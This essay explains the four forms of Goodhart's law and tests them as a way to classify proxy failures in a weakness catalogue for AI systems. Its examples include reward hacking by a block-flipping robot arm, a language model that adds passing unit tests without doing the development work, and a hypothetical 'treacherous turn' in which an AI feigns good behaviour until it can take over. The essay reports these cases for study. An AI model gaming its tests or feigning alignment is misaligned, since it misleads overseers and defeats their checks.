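# The four forms of Goodhart's law as a way to classify proxy failures in a weakness catalogue

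## Proxy failures, weakness catalogues and the measurement of agreement

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it measures once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on public policy, economic regulation and machine learning have since used it. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the law covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

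Software security specialists have spent decades sorting flaws by root cause in public catalogues such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A similar catalogue for AI systems would need entries for failures in which a system satisfied the measure but missed the goal. Whether one of Garrabrant's four forms could be listed as the root cause of such a failure depends on what the forms mean, what people want from a catalogue, and whether two people who read the same case would pick the same form.

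### Goal, proxy and pressure

Suppose a school wants its pupils to learn mathematics. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the head teacher uses scores from a yearly test. Learning is the goal and the score is the proxy, the measure that somebody optimizes in place of the goal. Until someone acts on the scores, they are a decent guide, because pupils who know more tend to score higher. The head then applies optimization pressure by picking the top scorers for a special class or offering prizes for high marks. The more pressure she applies, the more she gets of everything that raises a score, including luck, drill on old papers and copying. If scores rise and learning does not, this is a proxy divergence.

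Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put this in symbols. G is the true value of a system's state, and M is that state's value on the proxy. A "regulator" (here the head teacher) does not know enough to act on G and so acts on M. In their basic set-up, the regulator admits only states where M is at least a threshold c, so raising c means optimizing harder. A Goodhart effect occurs when the optimization makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

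Goodhart's own wording was about control in general. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2006) repeated the sentence unchanged three decades later, in an article on European monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned recollection on a central-banking blog, reads as if Goodhart wrote it. According to this account, central banks in the early 1970s targeted whichever monetary aggregate had shown the steadiest link with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those links had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the aggregates the banks had chosen. The writer calls the law a throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it.

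That would explain why the 1975 sentence contains no mechanism. The four forms are an attempt to supply one, or several, and Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. In one line each, with the school as the example:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses its noise, so the top scorers in any one test are partly the lucky ones.
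- Extremal: choosing by the proxy leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, so the very highest scores may not mean what ordinary good scores mean.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link, as when the head teacher raises the marks by hand.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals breaks the link, as when pupils copy from one another.

In AI, the best-known proxy failures are called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their cases is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking the block up and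 placing it, which is difficult, the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face just as well. When the specification is a reward or a score, as it was here, specification gaming is also called reward hacking.

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by April 2020. They expected the problem to get worse as algorithms improved, because a strong optimizer can find intricate loopholes that a weak one would miss. A collection like theirs is a natural starting point for a weakness catalogue.

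### What a weakness catalogue is for

MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains CWE, began numbering publicly disclosed security holes in 1999, and in 2006 the same team set out to sort their underlying causes. MITRE has separate lists for weaknesses, vulnerabilities and common methods of attack, which people often confuse in everyday speech. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product. An attack is the act of exploiting a vulnerability.

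The distinction carries over to proxies fairly well:

| | A program that serves files | The block-stacking arm |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Software builds a file path from user input and does not confine it to one directory | A reward measures one feature of the finished task in place of the finished task |
| Vulnerability | That flaw in one version of one product | The reward for the height of the bottom face, in that one training task |
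| Attack | A request whose path climbs out of the permitted directory | Flipping the block |

Oddly, the "attacker" in the right-hand column is the system under training, which has to optimize but need not have a goal opposed to the designer's.

MITRE applies this separation in its naming rules. According to its *Schema Documentation* (2026), an entry's name should avoid mentioning either the attack that exploits the weakness or the consequences. Collections of specification gaming tend to do the opposite because it makes a better story. "The robot flipped the block" is a memorable title, but it describes the attack and leaves the reader to work out the weakness.

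Recording the cause of each vulnerability lets an analyst count how many come from memory errors and how many from injected commands, and see whether either number is growing. Buyers can also compare rival security tools against the same list of weaknesses. But the main use is in choosing what to fix. MITRE argues that accurate mapping from vulnerabilities to causes directs investment and policy, and lets a manufacturer remove a whole class of faults during design, when removal is cheaper. An entry can also list mitigations, each with the phase of development where it applies and a grade for effectiveness. The lowest grade, "Discouraged Common Practice", is for measures that people often attempt although they are ineffective or highly risky.

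The same reasoning would apply to proxies. A laboratory would need to know whether its divergences came mostly from noise in its measures or from systems rewriting the scores, because it would spend its money differently in each case.

A weakness catalogue describes its entries along several dimensions. According to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, for instance, a mid-level weakness typically involves two or three of the following: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. The four forms of Goodhart's law could be one dimension among several in a catalogue of proxy failures.

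### Five requirements for a dimension

Security researchers spent a period proposing taxonomies and criticising each other's, and two works from 1998 recorded what they had learned. Following an earlier list by Amoroso, Howard and Longstaff (1998) say in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* that the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, sets requirements for the features used to classify each object. These must be objective (found in the object, not in the observer) and specific (one unambiguous value per object). There must be a clear procedure for extracting them, and several people who extract them independently must agree.

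For a single dimension of a catalogue, the two lists boil down to five requirements:

1. The values exclude one another, or overlap in a way that the scheme states.
2. Together the values cover all cases.
3. A coder (a person who assigns the values) can read the value off the evidence that a case report contains.
4. Different coders assign the same value to the same case.
5. The value tells the reader something about the remedy.

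The list no longer includes "accepted", because acceptance comes with years of use and can't be tested beforehand. The requirement about remedies is narrower than anything in the sources. Howard and Longstaff ask only that a taxonomy give insight into its field, and Krsul wants it to explain and predict, as chemists used the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements. A stricter standard seems fair because people open a weakness catalogue to repair something.

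Published schemes have failed to meet these requirements. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, start from exclusiveness, the idea that a taxonomy should identify each item uniquely. Their best counterexample, which Krsul retells, is a flaw in how xterm, a Unix terminal program, handled its log file. Under Aslam's 1995 scheme, the flaw was wrong permissions from the point of view of the attacking program, a failure to check access rights from that of xterm, and an error in the ordering of operations from that of the operating system. All three descriptions are true. The four forms can cause the same problem, since Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher who alters grades as a causal case if the teacher is the regulator and as a different case if the teacher is an agent regulated by someone else.

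A scheme whose categories overlap can still work if it has a rule for handling the overlap. MITRE maintains one arrangement of CWE that puts every weakness in exactly one category because this simplifies some kinds of analysis, though MITRE concedes that weaknesses can't be strictly sorted by a single characteristic. A similar rule would be important for the four forms, which Manheim and Garrabrant write often occur together.

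A classification scheme can appear to cover every case simply by including an "other" category. Howard and Longstaff found several such categories in a well-known scheme by Landwehr and colleagues and took them as a sign that the list might not be exhaustive. They also criticized schemes that sort every attack into corruption, leakage or denial of service, because these cover nearly everything but give little insight. The four forms of Goodhart's law provide only one more category than that, which is another reason to treat them as one dimension among several.

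The requirement that causes the most trouble in practice, I suspect most coders would agree, is the one about evidence.

 

Krsul's example is a scheme for network attacks that Howard had published a year earlier, whose top level was the type of attacker. Only 0.8% of the attacks that Howard wanted to classify came with that information, so a coder could not take even the first step with the rest. Intention raises a similar difficulty. Landwehr and colleagues separated deliberate flaws from inadvertent ones and thought the distinction easy to make in practice, but Krsul replied that no procedure existed for making it. The adversarial form depends on an agent's goals, which a short report of a failure may not mention. Deciding whether a case is a failure at all also requires some knowledge of what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place bad loopholes and brilliant unexpected solutions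 on one spectrum and know of no objective way to tell them apart.

Howard and Longstaff caution that a taxonomy approximates reality, and that even a satisfactory one will fall short somewhere, especially when the data are imprecise. The five requirements therefore work better as separate measurements than as a single pass-or-fail test.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement between coders is the requirement that comes with a standard number. Suppose two coders read the same 100 case reports, each assigns one of the four forms to every case without consulting the other, and they agree on 76. Whether 76 is good depends on how often they would have agreed by dealing out their labels blind. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

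κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The fraction is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

If both coders assign each of the four forms to 25 of the 100 cases, they would both choose "regressional" by chance in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the cases. The same is true of the other three forms, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. With an observed agreement of 0.76, κ = (0.76 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.68.

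If both coders instead put 70 cases in one form and 15, 10 and 5 in the others, chance agreement becomes 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.525, nearly all of it from the most common form. The coders still agree on 76 cases, but κ falls to (0.76 − 0.525) / 0.475, or about 0.49. They would have to agree on 85 cases to bring κ back to 0.68.

When one form dominates, coders can agree on a high percentage of reports while knowing only which form is common. κ corrects for this, which is why it drops even though the coders agree exactly as often as before. If one coder assigned the dominant form to all 100 reports without opening them, and the other worked carefully and found 70 cases of it, they would agree on 70 reports. Chance agreement would also be 0.70, so κ would be 0.

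Kappa also does not show where the coders disagree. In the lopsided example, the 76 agreements might consist of 60 cases in the dominant form and 16 in the rarer ones, or of 70 and 6. Both splits give a κ of about 0.49. With the first split, the coders mostly differ over where the dominant form ends, and when both place a case outside it, they choose the same rarer form 16 times out of 20. With the second, they agree perfectly on which cases belong to the dominant form but match on only 6 of the remaining 30, fewer than the 12 or so that blind labelling would produce. A catalogue could use the first pair's labels for most purposes, but only the dominant category would be usable from the second pair. A study of the four forms therefore needs to report agreement and the number of cases for each form, alongside the overall κ.

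Comparing kappas across studies is risky for the same reason, since a different mix of cases changes the chance term even if the coders are equally skilled. A researcher who tried to avoid this by assembling 25 cases of each form would first need someone to sort the cases into forms, and the reliability of that sorting is what the study is meant to test. Kappa measures whether coders apply a label alike, so two coders who share a misreading of "extremal" will still agree. Checking whether the label is correct takes other evidence, such as an experiment in which the researcher sets the cause of the failure in advance.

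## The four forms: their models and the tests that separate them

If a case report says that a school's scores rose but its pupils' learning did not, a coder with only a one-line definition of each form could defend choosing any of the four. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) gave each form a small model, and Manheim and Garrabrant later divided three of the forms into subforms with their own models. The models are simple enough to work through with numbers, which helps to tell the forms apart.

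Without the models, definitions of the forms drift from their original meanings. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the regressional form as a correlation that exists in training and degrades under optimization pressure. In Garrabrant's regressional model, however, the rule connecting goal and proxy does not change as the pressure increases. Coders who learned the form from the 2026 description could misclassify extremal cases as regressional.

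### Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise

The regressional model is M = G + noise. For example, a pupil's score (M) is what she has learned (G) plus her luck on the day (noise). In this example, learning and luck are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average 0 and variance 1. The head teacher picks a pupil who scored 4. How much has that pupil learned?

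For normal variables like these, the expected goal is a fixed fraction of the proxy:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The fraction here is 1/2, so pupils who score 4 have an expected G of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck. Their individual G values vary around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

The fraction is also 1/2 for a pupil who scored 1. The gap between score and learning grows from 0.5 to 2 as the head selects for higher scores, but a pupil who scored 4 is still expected to have learned more than one who scored 3. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four forms and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy is not exactly the goal. *New paper*, his institute MIRI's announcement of the 2018 paper, gives an example from basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not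 be as good as the best player, who is 6′3″.

Noise can be correlated with the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out the case in which the two are normally distributed with covariance c, and the fraction becomes (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(noise) + 2c). On a better test, with a noise variance of 0.25, a score of 4 implies an expected G of 3.2 if luck and learning are unrelated. If they rise together (c = 0.25), the expected G drops to 2.9, because more of any high score is luck. If weaker pupils tend to be luckier (c = −0.25), the expected G is 4 and the shortfall disappears.

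The correlation between score and learning within the selected group does weaken as selection gets stricter, which makes the 2026 definition less strange than it looks. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that for normal variables this correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. They estimate that the proxy stays informative as long as the selected share is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the goal. At ε = 0.2, the head teacher could select only the top four or so pupils in a million and the score would still be informative.

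### Extremal: the relationship changes at high proxy values

A school that has only seen scores between 0 and 2 might conclude that learning (G) rises one for one with scores (M). Suppose the true relationship is G = M − 0.05M². Between 0 and 2, the school's straight line, G = M, is wrong by at most 0.2, which ordinary noise would hide. At M = 10, the line predicts a G of 10, but G is actually 5, its maximum. By M = 20, G has fallen back to 0.

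Manheim and Garrabrant call this subform model insufficiency. One relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator learned a simplified version that is accurate only near her data. In machine learning, this happens when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms were small in the observed region, and then selects for large values, where those terms matter.

In the other subform, change in regime, the relationship between M and G changes past some boundary. Let G = M up to 5 and G = M − 8 above it. At M = 5 the regulator has a G of 5, and just past it she has slightly more than −3. If she pushes on to M = 10, she expects a G of 10 and gets 2. She would have to pass M = 13 to do better than she did at 5. No amount of data on scores below 5 would reveal the −8, though better statistics on those scores might have revealed a missing squared term.

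Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. A gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, which changes the relationship between measured wind and damage at those speeds. Even if the gauge is accurate, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. MIRI's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, whose height was caused by a pituitary disorder and who needed leg braces to walk.

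A limit on the possible outcomes can break a proxy just as a bend in the relationship between M and G can. Garrabrant's mathematical example starts with two correlated normal variables and removes every point outside a large circle. Take a correlation of 0.8, variances of 1 and a circle of radius 5. At M = 3 the circle hardly matters, and the expected G is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. At M = 4.8 the same rule predicts 3.84, but every point still inside the circle has a G between −1.4 and 1.4. At the far edge M is 5 and G is 0. A regulator who draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest M will at first improve both, and she needs an enormous number of draws to get near the edge. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, says the frightening property of the extremal form is that weak optimization may give no sign that the proxy is going to break.

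Remove the circle and the extremal failure goes away, while the regressional shortfall remains.

### Causal: the regulator changes something

So far the head teacher has only chosen among pupils, but now she intervenes. Suppose good teaching, C, raises both learning, G, and scores, M, so that G = C + noise and M = C + separate noise, where C and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. If she picks a pupil who scored 4, the expected values of C and G are both 2, as in the regressional example. If she takes a random pupil's paper and writes a 4 on it, the expected G is 0. Changing the score directly in this way is metric manipulation, the simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's three causal subforms.

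In an intermediary intervention, the regulator changes a variable that lies between the goal and the proxy. For example, learning (G) makes pupils fluent in exam-style questions, and fluency raises scores. If each step adds noise with a variance of 1, a pupil picked for a score of 4 has an expected G of 1.3. But if teachers drill randomly chosen pupils until their fluency is 4, those pupils' average score is 4 and their average G is still 0.

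In a shared-cause intervention, the head improves the teaching until C is 4 for everyone. Average scores and average learning both reach 4, better than anything she got by selecting. But the correlation between them falls from 0.5 to 0, because the pupils now differ only in their separate noises. A pupil who scores 6 has learned no more, on average, than one who scores 2. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because the statistical relationship has collapsed, though they say the outcome need not be worse than doing nothing. It would belong in a catalogue of failures only if somebody went on to optimize the score and learning did not improve.

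This failure can occur even when the original model is good. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. If she builds enough of them in one area, the windmills slow the wind.

A regulator can also be wrong about causes without producing a causal failure. If she overlooks an intermediary but only selects, the intermediary just adds noise, which lowers the expected G at M = 4 from 2 to 1.3 in the example above. Manheim and Garrabrant would treat that as a worse regressional effect. If she overlooks a shared cause and selects among pupils who all have the same C, the score gives her no information, which they say resembles the extremal form. If she overlooks some additional cause of the scores, the failure is regressional if that cause is distributed like the noise she had allowed for, and extremal otherwise. A report that mentions a mistake about causation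 is therefore weak evidence for the causal form, and the coder has to find an intervention before assigning it.

Garrabrant said in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example. Machine learning systems now act much more than they did then, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* lists an example in which a language model adds unit tests (small automatic checks on code) that pass, without doing the development work that normally makes tests a sign of correct code.

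### Adversarial: someone else has a goal

The adversarial form covers two situations, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment and cobra effects. In adversarial misalignment, an agent with its own goal knows which proxy the regulator will use and gets its selection in beforehand. Their model of it, named after Campbell's law (a close relative of Goodhart's), has two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

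M_A = G_A · X

The subscript R marks the regulator and A marks the agent. Suppose the head of a selective school, the regulator, admits pupils by their exam score (M_R), which is learning (G_R) plus a knack for exams (X). A tutoring company, the agent, decides which pupils sit the exam and wants the places to go to families who will spend money on tutoring later (G_A). It ranks pupils by G_A times X.

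This product looks useless for ranking, because below-average values are negative and two negatives multiply to a positive. A family that will spend less than average and whose child has less than the average knack for exams can rank as high as a big spender with a gifted exam-taker. Manheim and Garrabrant accordingly say that the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over all states and turns positive in the region that the regulator selects. They specify only that X is normal with mean μ. If X is also independent of G_A, the covariance is μ × Var(G_A), so μ must be zero for the correlation to be zero. If μ were 1 instead, with a variance of 1 for X and a mean of 0 for G_A, the correlation would be 0.71 before any selection.

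The claim is right, and the effect is large, when X, G_R and G_A are all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Among pupils who score 4, the average X is 2, and the correlation between G_A and M_A is 0.94. If the company enters only pupils for whom G_A · X is above 4, it gains nothing before the exam, because the average G_A of its candidates is 0. The head then admits those who score 4. This excludes nearly all the candidates with a negative X, who come from the families who would not have paid. The average G_A of the admitted pupils is about 2.0, and their average learning is about 1.3, compared with 2 without the company.

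Cobra effects arise when the regulator offers an incentive that adds her proxy to the agent's goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, as the breeders did with the supply of snakes. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects. For example, a teacher with a bonus for high average scores could enter only the pupils who did well in a practice test, which would raise the average without anybody learning anything.

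An agent can thus work through any of the other three forms, using noise, extreme values or an intervention. A case is adversarial because of who caused the failure, regardless of which form they used.

### Four questions for a coder

Garrabrant gives a test for the causal form outright, which is that causal failures go away if one samples a world with a high proxy value and does not intervene to bring it about. His uncut normal distribution supplies another, for telling extremal from regressional. With Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions added, the remarks make a procedure:

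| Question | Form if yes | What the coder must know |
|---|---|---|
| Would the failure vanish if someone sampled states with the same proxy value and changed nothing? | Causal | Which variable the regulator changed, and how high G is in untouched states with an equally high M |
| Would it vanish if the original relationship held at every proxy value? | Extremal | The range in which people first observed the relationship, and how G and M are related outside it |
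| Did another agent with its own goal produce it? | Adversarial | Who acted, what that agent wanted, and whether it knew the proxy |
| Is noise all that remains? | Regressional | How the noise is distributed, and how G turned out across many selected states |

The coder should answer every question rather than stop at the first yes. If the answer about agents is yes, that decides the form, and the coder keeps any other yes as a note on how the agent did it. For example, cobra breeding is an intervention, so it passes the sampling test, and a coder who stopped there would file it as causal. But Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that form for actions by the regulator. The question about noise goes last because noise is present in nearly every case, and asking about it earlier would put nearly every case under that form.

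In the arithmetic example, the sampling test clearly separates the two cases, giving 2 if the head picks a pupil with a 4 and 0 if she writes the 4 herself. To apply the test to a real case, the coder needs states with a high proxy value that nobody tampered with, and these may not exist. A trained system also complicates the test because training selects among policies (rules for choosing actions), and the selected policy then intervenes in its environment.

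The extremal question is hard to settle because some kinds of noise can look like a change in regime. Suppose that scores measure learning perfectly, except that in one paper out of a thousand a clerk adds 10 points by mistake. Learning is normal with a variance of 1, as before. Pupils who score at least 2 have an average G of 2.3. The average is 1.9 for those who score at least 3, and only 0.13 for those who score at least 4, because hardly anyone truly reaches 4 and almost every such paper is a clerical error. Expected learning drops sharply at high scores even though the same rule, goal plus independent noise, holds at every score.

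El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same shape with smoother noise. Their goal varied evenly between 0 and 1, and their noise followed a power law, a distribution in which huge values turn up occasionally. As selection increased, expected G rose, then fell sharply, and ended up where it would have been without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common, then selecting on the proxy achieves nothing in the limit.

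The clerk's case could be classed as regressional or extremal. In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post from which the paper grew, its writers say they wanted to study the regressional form, which naturally led them to assume independence. They associate the extremal form with errors that depend on the goal. On that reading, the clerk's case is regressional. A coder who looks only at the curve of expected G against M would follow the wording of the question and call it extremal. The procedure therefore has to state that "relationship" means the mechanism that produces M from G, and the coder has to know whether the errors depend on the goal.

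Small departures from independence matter too. The same discussion gives a counterexample in which G is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise, so the proxy is perfect for every unusually good state. If the error were independent of G and always had variance 4, expected G would rise without limit as selection got stronger. Here it levels off (at 1, not 0 as the discussion says), because at high proxy values mediocre states with large errors outnumber the good ones. Few incident reports contain this kind of information about the error distribution.

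The coder needs a different kind of evidence to answer the question about agents. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that the regressional and extremal forms have statistical definitions while the adversarial form is about agents, so no amount of data on G and M alone will answer it. The absence of an outside agent doesn't rule out the adversarial form. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a large enough space of possible solutions is bound to include some that behave as adversaries, and that these may go undetected until the test is over.

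A coder needs more than one case to conclude that a failure is only noise. In the first example, a pupil with a score of 4 has learned nothing, or less than nothing, about one time in 400. So a single incident with a high proxy value and no gain in the goal is possible under the regressional form but unlikely, and ten in a row would practically rule out that model. Most collections contain reports of single incidents, which leave the question open. The coder can use the amount of optimization, but only as a rough hint. Demski and Garrabrant expect the forms to start appearing in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger.

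### The remedy for each form

For a purely regressional problem, Garrabrant advises continuing to choose the option with the highest proxy value and looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. If the regulator also wants an unbiased estimate of the goal, she can calculate its expected value from the proxy, or take a second measurement whose errors are independent of the first. The pupil who scored 4 will score 2 on average on a second test. Machine-learning researchers take this kind of second measurement when they set some data aside for testing.

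The advice to take the highest value assumes well-behaved noise. With the careless clerk, a regulator who followed it would select almost nothing but clerical errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the noise has a heavy tail, a correlation of 0.99 between goal and proxy does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, and that safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A regulator who knows how the noise behaves can sometimes do better. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which the goal has a variance of 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with even odds. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a G of −1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a G of 2, so the lower score is the better choice. In most cases of interest, though, she either doesn't know how the noise behaves or can't carry out the calculation because it is too large.

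For the extremal form, Garrabrant recommends aiming for a proxy value that is high, but not so high that it leads to unfamiliar situations. One method is quantilization, in which the regulator starts from a distribution of options whose average error is at most c, keeps the fraction f with the highest proxy values, and picks one of them at random. Even if all the error is in those top options, she will overestimate her choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1, the average overestimate is at most 1 if she picks from the top 10%, and at most 10 if she picks from the top 1%. Demski and Garrabrant point out that nobody has said where the trusted distribution or the value of c would come from.

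The other method is regularization, which penalizes departures from some starting point. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they commonly penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this can fail if the reward has a heavy-tailed error. A model could behave as before nearly all the time but very occasionally produce an output whose reward is hugely inflated by error. This could make its average reward arbitrarily high while barely increasing KL divergence, and the model would be no more useful than the original. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so this failure is more a concern for future rewards than for those two. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that real errors are not independent of the goal, as their theorems assume when they show that regularization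 works.

A regulator can avoid causal failures altogether by choosing among existing states instead of changing them. Garrabrant's example is someone who compares algorithms on a set of test inputs, since choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs. If the regulator has to intervene, she should first use statistical methods to check that the proxy really causes the goal. In the school, she would find that the proxy doesn't cause the goal, and that better teaching would raise both.

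Garrabrant offers the least help with the adversarial form. He suggests keeping the proxy secret, which may work against people, but he doubts it would work against a superintelligent opponent. His other idea is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything of their own to the result. He says this is not a good plan and notes that it is the opposite of his advice for the extremal form. For example, if the proxy is getting to Mars as quickly as possible, the winning plan may contain nothing added by adversaries, but it will probably involve an acceleration that no passenger could survive.

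## Whether the definitions give separate and complete classes

A coder who answers all four questions about a case will often answer yes to more than one, as Manheim and Garrabrant expected. This overlap alone need not make a classification useless, since a doctor can tell two diseases apart even when a patient has both.

Suppose the head teacher drills every pupil on old papers, which adds 2 points to each score and nothing to learning, and then picks a pupil who scored 6. As before, learning and luck are independent, each with a variance of 1. The pupil's expected G is 2, which is 4 points below the score. Two of those points come from the drill, which is a causal failure, and two from luck, which is a regressional one. If a catalogue allows only one form per case, the coder has no reason to prefer either. If it allows several, she can list both, and the overlap does no harm.

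A single event can also fit two definitions, which is a worse problem. A teacher who alters grades is a causal case if she chose the measure and an adversarial case if someone else did, even though the scores and the learning are the same either way.

The classes overlap because the definitions sort cases in two different ways. The regressional and extremal definitions describe how the relationship between goal and proxy broke, while the adversarial definition describes who broke it. The causal definition describes both, because it requires an intervention made by the regulator. An adversary works through one of the other three forms, so every adversarial case can also be classified by how the relationship broke.

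The confusion appears in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), which gives a formula for how far an agent's behaviour shifts once it knows the rule that scores its reports, and calls this an instance of causal Goodhart. The definitions suggest the case is adversarial, because an agent with its own interests changed its behaviour. But someone else chose the scoring rule, and "causal" is a natural word for behaviour that changes because a rule does.

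### Asking how and who separately

The obvious repair is to split the list into two dimensions, one for how the relationship broke and one for the party responsible:

| | The regulator | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The head picks the top scorer in a single test | A tutoring company enters pupils with a knack for exams |
| Different relationship at extreme values | A coach recruits by height alone and ends up with someone who needs leg braces | A scout who earns a fee per inch sends the coach the same person |
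| Intervention | The head raises the marks by hand | People breed cobras for the bounty |

All of Manheim and Garrabrant's subforms fit in this table. The three kinds of causal failure go in the bottom left cell and the normal cobra effect in the bottom right. The non-causal cobra effect fits either of the two cells above that, and adversarial misalignment fits any cell in the right-hand column. Both versions of the teacher who alters grades now count as intervention and differ only in the party. The coder also doesn't need a special rule to stop cobra breeding from counting as causal.

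Some overlaps remain after the split because they concern only how the proxy fails. One is the ignored shared cause, where the head selects among pupils who have all had the same teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant liken this case to the extremal form because the regime has changed, but the scores in that group may be ordinary, and their remaining variation is noise. A column for parties can't settle the classification because no second party is involved. A broader value, such as "the relationship differs in the selected group", would probably work better than "extremal".

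A more awkward problem is that the distinction between noise and a changed relationship can depend on what the regulator believed, because a cause of the scores that she overlooked counts as noise only if it is distributed like the noise she allowed for. Suppose two schools have identical pupils, tests and clerical errors, but one head allows for an occasional 10-point error in her model and the other allows only for small errors. If both select the same pupil for the same inflated score, the first has a regressional failure and the second has an extremal one. This conflicts with Krsul's requirement that a feature should be in the object and not in the observer, and a coder would need to see the regulator's model to make the distinction. Recording the actual distribution of the errors would avoid this problem but would depart from the original definitions.

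The party can also be unclear. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats a "treacherous turn" as adversarial. In this case, an AI behaves as people want while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own ends once it can. The proxy is good behaviour in training, and the AI plainly counts as another agent. The block-stacking arm had no aim beyond the reward its designers gave it, so it seems doubtful that it counts as another agent, but the designers didn't flip the block either. The dimension needs a third value for the optimized system itself.

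### The objections to the adversarial form, and Manheim's reply

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that categories are very hard to prove exclusive and exhaustive when some are defined statistically and one is defined in terms of agents. It largely accepts this problem because no single formalism seems able to capture the law. Using separate dimensions for statistics and agents answers most of the objection, because the two are no longer alternatives within one classification.

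He also found the adversarial form too broad to be very useful, and tried to subdivide it by asking how someone can give an agent the wrong incentives. The agent's best available outcome may be one the designer doesn't want, or that outcome may be fine but the incentives along the way to it distorted. An example of the second is a tax that takes 10% of all income from people who earn up to $100,000 and 15% of all income from people who earn more. A person who earns $100,000 keeps $90,000, and one who earns $101,000 keeps $85,850. She would have to earn about $105,900 to be as well off as before, so she has a reason to stop at the threshold even if everyone agrees that more income is better.

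In another of his examples, an agent was supposed to navigate a room. The episode ended if it left the room, and the programmer had set no penalty for leaving. Negative rewards were common inside the room and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave immediately and finish with a reward of zero.

His last group is corrupted information. For example, executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings. He wondered whether this belongs with wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. The groups are useful, but they describe where the flaw lies in the incentive, which is different from who exploited it. A catalogue could record the flaw's location in yet another dimension.

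In a reply under the post, Manheim agreed that the adversarial form was less clear than the others. He had left it out of a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, because he didn't yet understand well enough how failures with several agents worked. His attempt to work this out came in a paper. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four failures that need only one agent, but they are not Garrabrant's four. The adversarial form is gone, and the two extremal subforms, model insufficiency and change in regime, count separately alongside the regressional and causal forms. He then adds five ways for several agents to produce failures:

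- accidental steering
- coordination failures
- adversarial misalignment
- input spoofing and filtering
- goal co-option or direct hacking

One of the two people who defined the subforms replied that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This is close to separating how a failure happens from who is involved.

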